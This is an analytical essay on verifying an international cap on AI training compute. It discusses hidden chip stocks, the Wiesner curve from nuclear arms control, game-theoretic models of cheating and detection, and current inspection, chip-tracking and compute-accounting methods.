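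A lower cap should affect supply-chain tracking less, because a manufacturer can record each chip it sells, wherever it ends up. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of data centres partly for this reason. But Scher and colleagues' ratings for this method are hard to reconcile. In a second table, for governments searching their own territory, they rate sales records only somewhat useful at 100 chips and below. Yet a government would have complete records at home, while foreign inspectors might see only samples.

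Inspections are useful for data centres of most sizes because someone standing inside one can immediately tell what it is. But inspectors first need other evidence that makes them suspect a site. Baker and colleagues suggest that records from suppliers of specialised data-centre equipment could help, as could checking declared buildings for hidden rooms. They expect inspectors to struggle with sites that are well hidden, such as underwater, and run with strict secrecy.

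### The chips that inspectors missed

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect only the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable as the cap falls. A handful of companies make advanced AI chips, the machines that produce them and the memory they use, so inspectors could track every new chip from the factory. If that worked, inspectors would only have to search for chips that already existed when the agreement began, and the hidden stock would stop growing.

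A hidden stock of chips matters more as the cap falls, even if the stock never grows. Suppose a state has hidden 1,000 H100-equivalents, which can perform 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is about 9% of a 10^26 cap, so the state would gain little by adding the hidden chips to a legal run. The same amount of compute is 86% of a 10^25 cap, more than eight times a 10^24 cap, and 86 times a 10^23 cap.

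The same calculation shows how many chips inspectors could miss without allowing a violation. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips counts as one H100-equivalent, the 11,600 that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days are about 0.06% of the total, and the 116 that could reach 10^24 are about six in a million. If all the missed chips ended up with one violator, a counting method that missed one in ten thousand would be accurate enough for the 10^26 cap but far too inaccurate for the 10^24 cap.

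Present knowledge falls short of both, since around a million chips may be unaccounted for. Most of them probably belong to scattered owners with nothing to hide, so the figure is only an upper bound on the size of a secret programme. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. They also argue that newly made, monitored chips won't soon make the old ones irrelevant, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

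Comparing hidden chips with the cap makes most sense for a government that fears falling behind a rival. A government that fears a dangerous model, whoever trains it, should care about the 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP that 1,000 hidden chips can perform in 100 days, which is the same under every cap. Better algorithms make those FLOP more dangerous. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after two years the same chips can do in 100 days what would originally have taken 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Because this happens at any cap, leaving the cap high would make compliance easier to check but would not make the hidden chips less dangerous.

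Developers can also spread a training run on hidden chips over many sites, each of which might be too small to detect or to require a declaration. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original draft agreement did not deal with this well enough. It proposes counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed when deciding which clusters states must declare. According to a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments, this would nearly double a violator's costs. MIRI also expects that a frontier-scale run would need so many sites and technicians that someone would report it. This argument is good for very large runs but weaker under a low cap, because a run would need fewer sites and technicians to exceed it.

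### Wiesner's curve

Jerome Wiesner, who ran an electronics laboratory at MIT and sat on the US president's science advisory committee, described the same relationship for nuclear missiles in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He imagined a treaty that let each side keep enough well-protected missiles to strike back after a surprise attack. To gain from cheating, a state would have to hide enough extra missiles to destroy nearly all of the other side's force before the other side could respond.

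In Wiesner's example, each side has 200 missiles in concrete shelters. An attacker whose missiles have a median error of one mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. It could use its 200 legal missiles but would have to hide about 800 more, and Wiesner thought even modest inspection would detect them. If the treaty allowed each side only 20 missiles, a cheater would need to hide only 80 to have the same ratio of five attacking missiles to each target. If the treaty allowed none, a state with a few hidden missiles would face no nuclear retaliation.

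Wiesner concluded that a treaty outlawing missiles requires more certainty about small hidden forces than a treaty permitting many missiles. In his words, "the better the inspection the smaller the deterrent force required". The inspection required rises as the permitted number of weapons falls, a relationship that became known as the Wiesner curve. He did not trust the exact numbers, which are very sensitive to estimates of missile accuracy, but the direction of the relationship doesn't depend on them.

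He also thought uncertainty about existing stocks should limit how far the cuts went. Physical measurements of past production could leave between 50 and 500 large nuclear weapons unaccounted for, so he wanted to keep a small deterrent until there was considerable confidence in inspection. Unaccounted-for AI chips pose much the same problem, since they were also made before anyone was counting them for a treaty.

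The analogy is weaker on what protects a state if its rival cheats. The missiles Wiesner would let a state keep protect it, because a rival with a few dozen hidden missiles still could not attack safely. Under a compute cap, a government's legal model gives it no comparable protection against a rival's much more capable illegal one. The government may therefore be able to tolerate even less cheating than Wiesner's calculation suggests, in which case the required inspection would rise faster as the cap fell.

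### Whether a ban is easier to check than a limit

Wiesner's essay also argues, in the other direction, that partial measures could require more inspection than sweeping ones. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates proposed a warning system that did not limit weapons. Because missiles fly so fast, it would have needed constant observation at many places and extremely rapid communication between them. Inspectors monitoring complete disarmament could take days, weeks or months to respond, and Wiesner estimated that they would probably need no more staff than the warning system. They would also have little use for a network to detect underground nuclear tests, which was then holding up test-ban negotiations.

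A similar argument applies to compute. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP and inspectors find 10,000 chips training a model, they have to estimate how much computation the run has used, which depends on an uncertain utilisation rate. If nearly all training were illegal, inspectors would only need to establish that a large run is training. There should also be fewer false alarms, because there would be fewer innocent explanations. A ban on the chips themselves would be simpler still, because any large cluster would be a violation whatever it was computing. Scher and colleagues think that if all countries dismantled their AI chips and the industry that makes them, a state that later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

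A broader ban may also make inspection more acceptable. *Memorandum from Wiesner*, a government paper on the test ban, proposed also banning nuclear weapons research and ending the production of fissionable material for weapons. Wiesner expected this to "justify a higher level of control" while keeping essentially the same inspection system, with 20 inspections a year. By the same reasoning, a government might let more inspectors into its data centres if its rival were giving up more.

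Most of these advantages begin only once inspectors have found the cluster. A container with 116 chips looks the same from outside whether the law allows 10^24 FLOP or none. A complete ban on AI data centres would make the search somewhat easier, because there would be no legal data centres to buy specialised equipment for. A low training cap that left the data centres open would not have that effect.

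Under MIRI's draft, large clusters would stay open because companies would need them to run the existing models that remain legal. Inspectors would therefore have to establish whether a large, busy cluster was running an old model or training a new one.

The lower the cap, the less training time a violator would need to conceal. On Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 117 days to perform 10^26 FLOP but only 28 hours to perform 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 would need less than three hours for the 10^24 run. Even on the smaller cluster, that run would use little more than 1% of the computation available over 100 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of that computation, the other 5% would come to 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 4% of a 10^26 cap but more than four times a 10^24 cap.

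Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites. They argue that a lower cap would not in itself weaken the system there, because inspectors would monitor each chip individually, although it would raise the cost of enforcement. That holds if the monitoring captures nearly everything each chip does. If it leaves even a few per cent unexplained, a lower cap does matter at these sites too, as the calculation above shows.

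American and Soviet negotiators had a related dispute in 1961, described in Krass's *Verification: How Much Is Enough?* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 1985). The two governments signed a joint statement of principles for complete disarmament. The American negotiator, John McCloy, then said his government would accept it only if the forces each side still had could be checked against the agreed levels. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, would accept strict control over disarmament but not "control over armaments". Moscow regarded inspections of working military forces as spying. Under a compute cap that allowed existing models to run, inspectors would have to spend much of their time in working data centres, whose owners also have secrets to protect.

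Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to shut a site down completely. Inspectors can cut the power to all its chips from a single point and check that it stays off, which is much easier than working out what thousands of chips are computing. Doing this at every large cluster would make a low cap almost as simple to verify as a ban, but it would end the AI services that Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to preserve.

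## The case for making cuts wait for verification

A government that lowers its own compute cap while its rival only pretends to may fall behind without knowing it. The case for making cuts wait for verification grows out of that worry. It has four premises:

1. A state will not accept a cap if undetected cheating by its rival could leave it seriously worse off.
2. The loss from undetected cheating grows as the cap falls.
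3. Confidence in verification is now too low for deep cuts, but states can raise it.
4. The access that raises confidence also exposes secrets, so states grant it gradually.

If all four hold, cuts should follow gains in confidence. The parties would start with a high cap, let inspectors learn to check it, and lower it only as far as the inspectors can verify.

### What a state can lose to a cheat

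Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks the loss could be enormous. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei sells the technology he is making this forecast about, but a government doesn't have to be sure he is right to hesitate over a cap that its rival might secretly ignore.

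Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, turn this hesitation into a model. One state, B, could arm in secret. The other, A, offers B better terms for staying unarmed and watches for cheating. If B cheats, it pays a cost k and has a chance λ of succeeding in each period. A successful B uses its new strength to demand more, so A finds out. If the effort has not yet succeeded, A still has a chance τ of detecting it. Let S be the most that A can afford to offer for compliance, and G what B gains by arming successfully, compared with being caught. Leaving out the discount on future gains, B complies if

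[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that B loses its reward, multiplied by the size of the reward. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. Suppose that λ is 5%, k is 0.5 and S is 10. The chance of detection that A needs then depends on G:

| Gain from successful cheating, G | Lowest sufficient chance of detection per period, τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 16% |
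| 100 | 42% |
| 150 | 68% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. The more a state could gain by cheating, the better detection has to be. If cheating would gain little, a state can accept a limit with hardly any verification.

States have often accepted limits without inspections, as the great powers did in the naval treaties they signed between the world wars. These treaties are consistent with the premise because the signatories were confident even without inspections. Warships took years to build, mostly in the open, and American officials considered a large one "easy to count and difficult to hide".

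The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better test. It bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has never had an inspection system. Daley (2026), in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, partly blames the technology, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Later talks on adding inspections also failed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 and relied on its nuclear forces for deterrence, so it did not expect to lose much if the Soviet Union cheated.

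The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 were promises made without a treaty. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar promises eight days later. Thousands of warheads left service without any inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it had promised, but they had no agreed way to check.

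Bush's main fear in 1991 was that the Soviet Union would break up and lose control of its weapons. Inspections would have taken time to negotiate. In the years that followed, according to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many people who had championed binding treaties decided that voluntary openness and joint projects to secure and dismantle weapons could reduce shared nuclear dangers faster.

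Both episodes are compatible with the first premise, because both governments gave up weapons they hardly valued and neither thought it would be seriously worse off if others cheated. Governments might also accept a high compute cap with little or no verification if it interfered with few existing plans. But without stronger verification, they would not accept a deep cut to a technology that Amodei compares to nuclear weapons.

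Governments also weigh more than the fear of cheating. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful limits have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. A state that trails in AI might accept a badly verified cap because the cap would slow the leader, but the leader has the opposite incentive. Daley points out that if a large lead brings lasting dominance, the leading state has no reason to join even an agreement that only gives each side warning of the other's training runs. In that case, even perfect verification would not give the leader a reason to join.

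### Fear of the rival and fear of the technology

The second premise is sound for a government that mainly fears its rival. Breaking a lower cap takes fewer hidden chips, and a model trained in violation of it gives its owner a bigger lead over everyone who complied. Coe and Vaynman conclude, as Wiesner did, that banning nuclear weapons requires closer monitoring than limiting their number.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI fear instead that anyone who built a superintelligent AI, anywhere, would endanger everyone, and they note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%. Suppose a government believes that each uncontrolled project, its own or its rival's, independently carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If both race, the risk is 19%. If the government stops and the rival cheats, the risk is 10%, so stopping still removes nine percentage points of risk.

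Assuming that projects fail independently may overstate the benefit of restraint. Two projects that use the same methods may fail for the same reasons, in which case stopping one of them helps less. But a government that feared only the technology would still lose nothing by stopping. Its loss from a rival's cheating would not grow as its own cap fell, so it would want a low cap at once.

Real governments probably have both fears, and the mixture determines how much verification they need. Let a catastrophe cost 100 units and secretly falling behind cost 30. A government that gives each project a 10% chance of catastrophe saves about 9 units by stopping its own. It should be willing to stop as long as the chance that its rival cheats undetected is below 9/30, or 30%. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% saves only about 1 unit and should stop only if the chance of undetected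 cheating is below roughly 3%. (Both figures leave out the benefit of the rival's own restraint, which would make an agreement more attractive.)

Persuading a government that the technology is dangerous can therefore partly substitute for verification. At least in Washington, fear of the rival now seems stronger than fear of the technology, as Bessent's comments after the Shenzhen meeting suggested. The second premise holds for governments that think this way, though a frightening accident might change their minds within weeks.

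### Whether verification is what holds governments back

Few dispute that confidence in verification is too low for deep cuts today. It is much less clear that this is why governments haven't agreed on any. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it now, but say the political will doesn't exist. "Sufficient" is a strong word, given their own doubts about monitoring clusters of 16 chips. Their proposal relies on an untested combination of spies, inspectors, whistleblowers and the threat of enforcement.

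Daley is more cautious about the technology but agrees about the politics. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," he writes, and he assumes one in the rest of his article. Research on nuclear arms control gives some reason to think that this interest could be slow to appear. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* observes that the longer the world goes without the use of a nuclear weapon, the harder it becomes to recreate the alarm that drove Cold War negotiators. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the decline of nuclear arms control partly on domestic politics that punish compromise. Hostility alone may not prevent agreement, since Egel and Vaynman found in a 2021 War on the Rocks article that states have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones.

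Coe and Vaynman argue instead that domestic politics gets in the way mainly because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. With good enough monitoring, the hawks would have less to object to. Their best evidence is that talks on freezing strategic missiles failed in 1964, but a similar proposal succeeded a few years later in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). In between, reconnaissance satellites became good enough for each side to count the other's missiles without entering its territory.

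This comparison is suggestive, but satellites were not the only change. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964 and had largely caught up by the time of SALT I, so a freeze would no longer keep it behind. Technical and political causes are just as hard to separate in the case of the INF Treaty. American negotiators devised less intrusive inspections, but Soviet leaders also decided that their generals were resisting inspectors mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

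Verification and political will are probably both necessary, and the historical record doesn't show which matters more. For a compute cap in 2026, political will seems to be the first obstacle. Washington and Beijing are not negotiating a cap, so better inspections would not produce a cut this year. If they started to negotiate, verification would soon limit how low they could set the cap, and it takes a long time to improve. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Its history shows that technical work can proceed before a political agreement, but also that such work can be slow, and Daley thinks AI can't wait that long.

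Confidence may also fall in the meantime. Scher and colleagues expect AI hardware to spread if governments do nothing, which would make it harder to track. They think governments probably had no large secret facilities in 2025 but may build them once they grasp the stakes.

### Why access exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman built their model mainly to explain the fourth premise. Monitoring shows whether a state is complying, but inspectors may also learn things that would help their own government in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. The table above shows the lowest chance of detection that would deter cheating. But the inspected state can allow only so much openness before the other side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if that much openness gives inspectors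 at least the minimum chance of detecting cheating.

Suppose the inspected state can safely allow enough access for a 50% chance of detecting cheating. It can then agree to a limit where successful cheating is worth 100, which requires a 42% chance of detection, but not to one where it is worth 150, which requires 68%. A falling compute cap would move the parties from the first case towards the second, because each cut raises the chance of detection required but does not itself raise the maximum the state can safely allow.

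Iraq in the 1990s is a stark example of how little inspection a government may accept. American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of UN inspectors as evidence that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he obstructed them to protect his life. He lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search, and the office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but its government never felt able to allow the access that might have proved it.

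A government can have as much reason to hide weakness as strength. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government that had exaggerated its AI capacity, or that depended on a few fragile suppliers, would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

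The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would see at the sites they must visit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making the material into bombs. The material is produced slowly at a few large plants, but bombs could be made quickly at many military bases, so verifying the second ban would mean opening those bases to foreigners. The same reasoning helps explain the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which gave inspectors broad access to reactors and centrifuge plants but provided no monitoring of military bases.

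Daley draws on later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who separate two qualities of a technology that has both civilian and military uses. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one, and integration is how deeply the technology is woven into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is poor, and doing so reveals more unrelated secrets when integration is high. A technology with both problems is very hard to control by treaty, because governments are least willing to allow the checks that would work.

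Verification is harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses, and when inspections could expose unrelated secrets. Nuclear power has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, but such plants stand apart from most other industry, so foreign inspectors learn little else there. Missiles in fixed silos have neither problem, since satellites can see the silos, while biotechnology has both.

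AI computing lies somewhere between, depending on what inspectors are trying to establish. The location of a large cluster is fairly easy to check and gives away relatively little. What the cluster is doing is harder to check and more revealing, because the same chips may serve academic research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military planning. Daley notes that to confirm that a run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask about chip inventories, the connections between chips, network traffic and the training work itself. They could then learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how its leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. The lower the cap, the less inspectors can rely on checks of location and size, and the more they have to examine the use of individual chips, which is more sensitive.

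### Whether access has to come gradually

None of this shows that access will grow with time. Coe and Vaynman's ceiling limits access without implying a schedule for expanding it, and a state that feels threatened by inspectors has no reason to feel less threatened after the tenth visit than after the first. In the INF talks, inspections became acceptable because of a sensor that limited what they revealed, rather than through repeated contact. After Washington gave up on inspections at any time and place, its negotiators designed the sensor for a missile factory's exit. It showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

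Some evidence supports the gradual view. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from firing a nuclear weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) credits the two countries' earlier engagement for this. A lack of earlier engagement hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan. But sharing a safety device is easier than admitting inspectors, because the country sharing it chooses exactly what to reveal, and each country is safer if the other's weapons can't go off by accident.

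Coe and Vaynman suggest other ways around the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, if both states trusted it to be impartial and not to leak. Better remote sensing could reduce the need to enter a country. Open societies should also find it easier to reach agreements with one another, since much about them is already public, but this is little help to the United States and China.

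The fourth premise therefore needs rewording. States grant access when a check reveals less, or when they have less to fear from what it reveals. Both can happen gradually, but if the parties to an agreement wait without working on either, they could wait for a long time.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's article raises the possibility that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. His test case is an agreement weaker than a compute cap. The United States and China would each have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it, but they could train models of any size.

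Even this limited arrangement could start a cycle of shrinking access and growing doubt. The inspected state worries about what its rival could infer from its data, so it hands over less, which leaves the monitoring state less sure of its compliance. Better analysis, perhaps by AI, recovers some of what was lost but also extracts more secrets from the same records. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state must also consider what future systems could find in data that its rival stores today. It restricts access again, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

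His reasoning is persuasive, but he offers no measured evidence for it and no example of negotiations that failed because monitoring had improved. In the cases that Coe and Vaynman describe, monitoring technology helped: satellites helped SALT I, and the factory sensor helped the INF Treaty. But the satellites needed no access and the sensor checked only one thing, whereas software that finds more of everything in a data centre's logs needs access and reveals much more.

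In Coe and Vaynman's model, an improvement in verification helps if it increases detection faster than it increases exposure. Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, has the same aim. He argues that the system should separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected and kept. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage of the other information in six narrow verification tasks, but says it remains conjecture whether the approach can work against a hostile state.

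So confidence in verification may not rise steadily. A new method could improve detection but lead a government to refuse access, or a breakthrough in evasion could undo years of progress. This is a problem for any plan that assumes confidence will only increase, because the parties might lower the cap based on access that one of them later withdraws.

### From the premises to a treaty

Even if all the premises were true, they would not establish the conclusion, because they describe what governments will accept rather than how to design an agreement. A government without confidence in verification can refuse a cut whether or not the treaty ties cuts to verification. A formal link would add a promise that the cut will come once verification reaches the agreed standard, and that promise is useful only if the parties keep it.

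The premises also leave out ways to make cheating less tempting without improving detection. In the earlier table, reducing the gain from successful cheating from 150 to 100 lowers the required chance of detection from 68% to 42%. One way to reduce the gain would be to let each side keep the chips needed to resume training quickly, so that a cheater's lead would not last. But the same chips would help a state that decided to break out of the agreement openly.

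The argument for waiting leaves out algorithmic progress. While inspectors improve their methods, better algorithms let developers do more with the same capped compute, nine times as much after two years if efficiency triples every year. A government that mainly fears its rival may tolerate this because both sides can use the better algorithms, but a government that fears the technology itself should not. Making cuts wait is worthwhile only if confidence in verification grows fast enough to make up for the delay, and nobody has shown that it will.

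### Who reasons this way in 2026

The view closest to the third premise comes from employees of leading AI developers, more than 1,200 of whom signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. They say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories do not call for a stop or a pause. They argue that no single company or country can slow down alone.

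The employees want the tools before anyone decides on a slowdown, which is the same order as in the case for conditional cuts. But they did not endorse that case. The passages that Fortune quotes mention neither verification nor a compute cap, and the magazine calls the wording "slightly vague". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar position among the companies, whose leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, though none can risk slowing down alone. The first premise is the same claim about states.

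In his June essay, Amodei shares the fear behind the first premise but proposes a different response. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chip-making equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. The coalition would admit less like-minded countries if they were willing to meet its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Cooperation would therefore be conditional on accepting the coalition's rules, which include a rejection of AI-powered repression. A mutual cap would instead have to bind Beijing as an equal, without requiring it to accept those rules.

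Others want Washington and Beijing to leave limits out of their talks for now. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend regular meetings between technical experts on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Neither side would restrain itself in exchange for restraint by the other. Agreed red lines might come later, after confidence-building had restored "a minimum level of trust". MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with the former Biden administration official Chris McGuire, who wants the talks to produce agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

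MacCarthy and Schonander are gradualists too, but they hope to build a different kind of confidence. American and Chinese engineers could compare safety tests for years without learning where either country keeps its chips. Their talks might make the two governments less suspicious of each other and, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, make inspections seem less threatening, but they would not raise the chance of finding a covert cluster. If negotiators ever want to tie cuts to verification, someone will have to work separately on detecting such clusters.

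MacCarthy and Schonander have practical reasons for their modesty. A US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024 drifted into politics and trade because the American delegation consisted of technical experts while China's included political and foreign policy officials. The two also warn that if Washington used the talks to press China to restrict its open-source models, Beijing would see this as a disguised attempt to hold China back.

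### Chinese distrust of chip tracking

Beijing has at least as much reason to distrust American proposals to track AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. Whether or not the H20 had them, the regulator was right about the purpose of the lawmakers' plan, which was to enforce export controls against China, not to verify a shared limit.

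A record of where every advanced chip is would let inspectors check China's compliance with a cap, but it would equally help the United States find smuggled chips and cut off their supply. Amodei's coalition would want that information. American access rules can also change suddenly. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) records that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models the day after Amodei's essay appeared. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Washington later lifted the restriction on one of them but still reserves the more capable one for approved American users.

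Tracking only exported chips would also be one-sided, because the United States would learn about China's clusters while China would learn nothing about those in Virginia or Texas. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and their draft gives both countries' inspectors the same rights. Equal rights would resolve the complaint about fairness but would not stop either side from using the data for other purposes. Chinese officials who know that the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to spy have grounds to ask for more than a promise that the data will not be misused.

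A Chinese refusal to accept tracking would therefore be weak evidence of a secret cluster, because an innocent government with these worries would refuse too. But American officials treated Iraqi refusals as a sign of guilt even when some of their own analysts offered another explanation. A government that made the same mistake about chips would become more suspicious just when it needed to agree on the next cut.

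## What inspection, chip tracking and reporting can show today

To check a compute cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are, how many there are, whether they are training a model or only running one, and how large each training run was. With today's tools, inspectors can locate and count chips fairly well at sites that a state has declared. They are much less able to determine what the chips are doing or to find chips that a state has hidden.

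Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's account of its computing is true, that the computing follows the rules, that declared clusters did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A careful violator will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in three of the tasks but only 30% in the fourth, they have a 30% chance of catching that violator.

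The most detailed estimates of readiness are in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher and Thiergart completed in November 2024. They assume the violator is a leading state with physical access to its own chips and billions of dollars to spend on evasion. They want verification and enforcement to make a violation at least a hundred times more costly for such a state, though weaker methods can still help when combined.

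### Remote sensing

Satellites can photograph data centres and the power infrastructure that supplies them, and infrared sensors can pick out buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Scher and Thiergart think governments could use both within a year. These methods show where large facilities are, but are unlikely to show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers, let alone what its computers are doing.

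A determined state can also hide the power supply. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply, so a state might run a large cluster without connecting it to the grid. They think a search for data centres may work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips need to be found.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a state could clearly evade them. But evading them might expose the state in other ways. For example, few companies have built data centres underwater, so hiring one would add to the number of people who could report the state.

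### On-site inspections

Inspectors can establish how many chips a declared site holds by checking a random sample against a list of identity numbers. Cameras inside the building and joint control of its gates make it hard to move chips between visits. The START treaty used similar monitoring of gates and perimeters. Scher and Thiergart expect counting to take less than a year to set up and gate monitoring to take less than two. They estimate one to three years for identifiers that are harder to fake than ordinary serial numbers, which would not stop a state from passing off one chip as another.

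Inspectors need to check more chips as the cap falls. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if enough are missing to reach the cap in a 100-day run. They would need to check about 25 chips for a cap of 10^26 FLOP, 260 for 10^25 and 2,600 for 10^24. Even 2,600 is manageable, provided that inspectors recognise every missing or fake chip in the sample. Counting is therefore one of the few methods that could still work after deep cuts to the cap, but it measures a site's capacity rather than its past use.

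A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a place the state has not declared. It depends on a lead from another source, and the state may refuse it. A treaty could make refusal itself a breach, so inspectors would not have to prove what was inside. However, Iraq's example shows that a state may refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and a temporary pause of the cluster. A pause is especially useful under a compute cap because a disputed run could otherwise finish before the two sides agreed on an inspection visit.

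### Whether the chips are training

Inspectors can check that a cluster is switched off, but many clusters will stay on to run existing models. For these, limiting the connections between chips is the most promising method available soon. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on different parts of the data and constantly exchange gradients, which are used to adjust the model's parameters. Chips that run a finished model mostly need to send and receive text, which is far less data.

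An operator could divide its cluster into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors would check the network equipment and cabling without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year, using existing technology.

The lowest cap that pods could support depends on their size. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, a pod of 128 H100-equivalents would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP but only 90 days to reach 10^24. Pods of that size would be a reasonable safeguard for a 10^25 cap but would not protect MIRI's cap of 10^24. Smaller pods would help, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that running large models efficiently takes dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips. They also warn that slow links might rule out legal uses that involve images or video, and that better distributed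 training methods could let separate pods work together anyway.

Power use is another clue to whether chips are training a model or running one, since the two often use chips differently. On its own it is easy to fake, because a state could disguise its training by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20%. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code for a short time while they record the power use of an approved task. The inspectors could then leave and watch only for departures from that pattern. This would take up to two years to prepare, and the inspectors would have to return whenever the operator changed its software. They might also struggle to confirm that the chips were running the code they had been shown.

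### How large a run was

Inspectors can check the size of a declared run by repeating small parts of it. The developer keeps a full record of the run, including its data, code, settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during the run. Inspectors pick a few stretches between checkpoints at random, rerun them on other chips, and check whether they get roughly the same results. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

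Neither side would want the other to control the chips that do the checking, because those chips would hold some of the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a small trusted cluster that the inspecting side would supply, secure and operate, while the inspected side would supervise it and limit what information could leave the building. Nobody has yet built such a cluster to the standard that rival states would need. Researchers also still need a reliable way to detect a developer that fabricates a record to match results it never computed. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium and expect it to take one to five years.

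Even a truthful record does not show that the chips did nothing else. To check this, inspectors would have to compare the declared work with the total work the chips could have done, a method called compute accounting. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate the total. If the declared run should have taken 60 days but the chips were busy for 100, the operator would need to explain the other 40.

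Declared training compute is difficult to verify because extra operations can have innocent explanations. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 FLOP might involve 1.5 × 10^25 operations, in an example from Scher and Thiergart. A dishonest operator could claim that the additional 5 × 10^24 operations were repetition of this kind. That amount is half of a 10^25 cap but five times a 10^24 cap.

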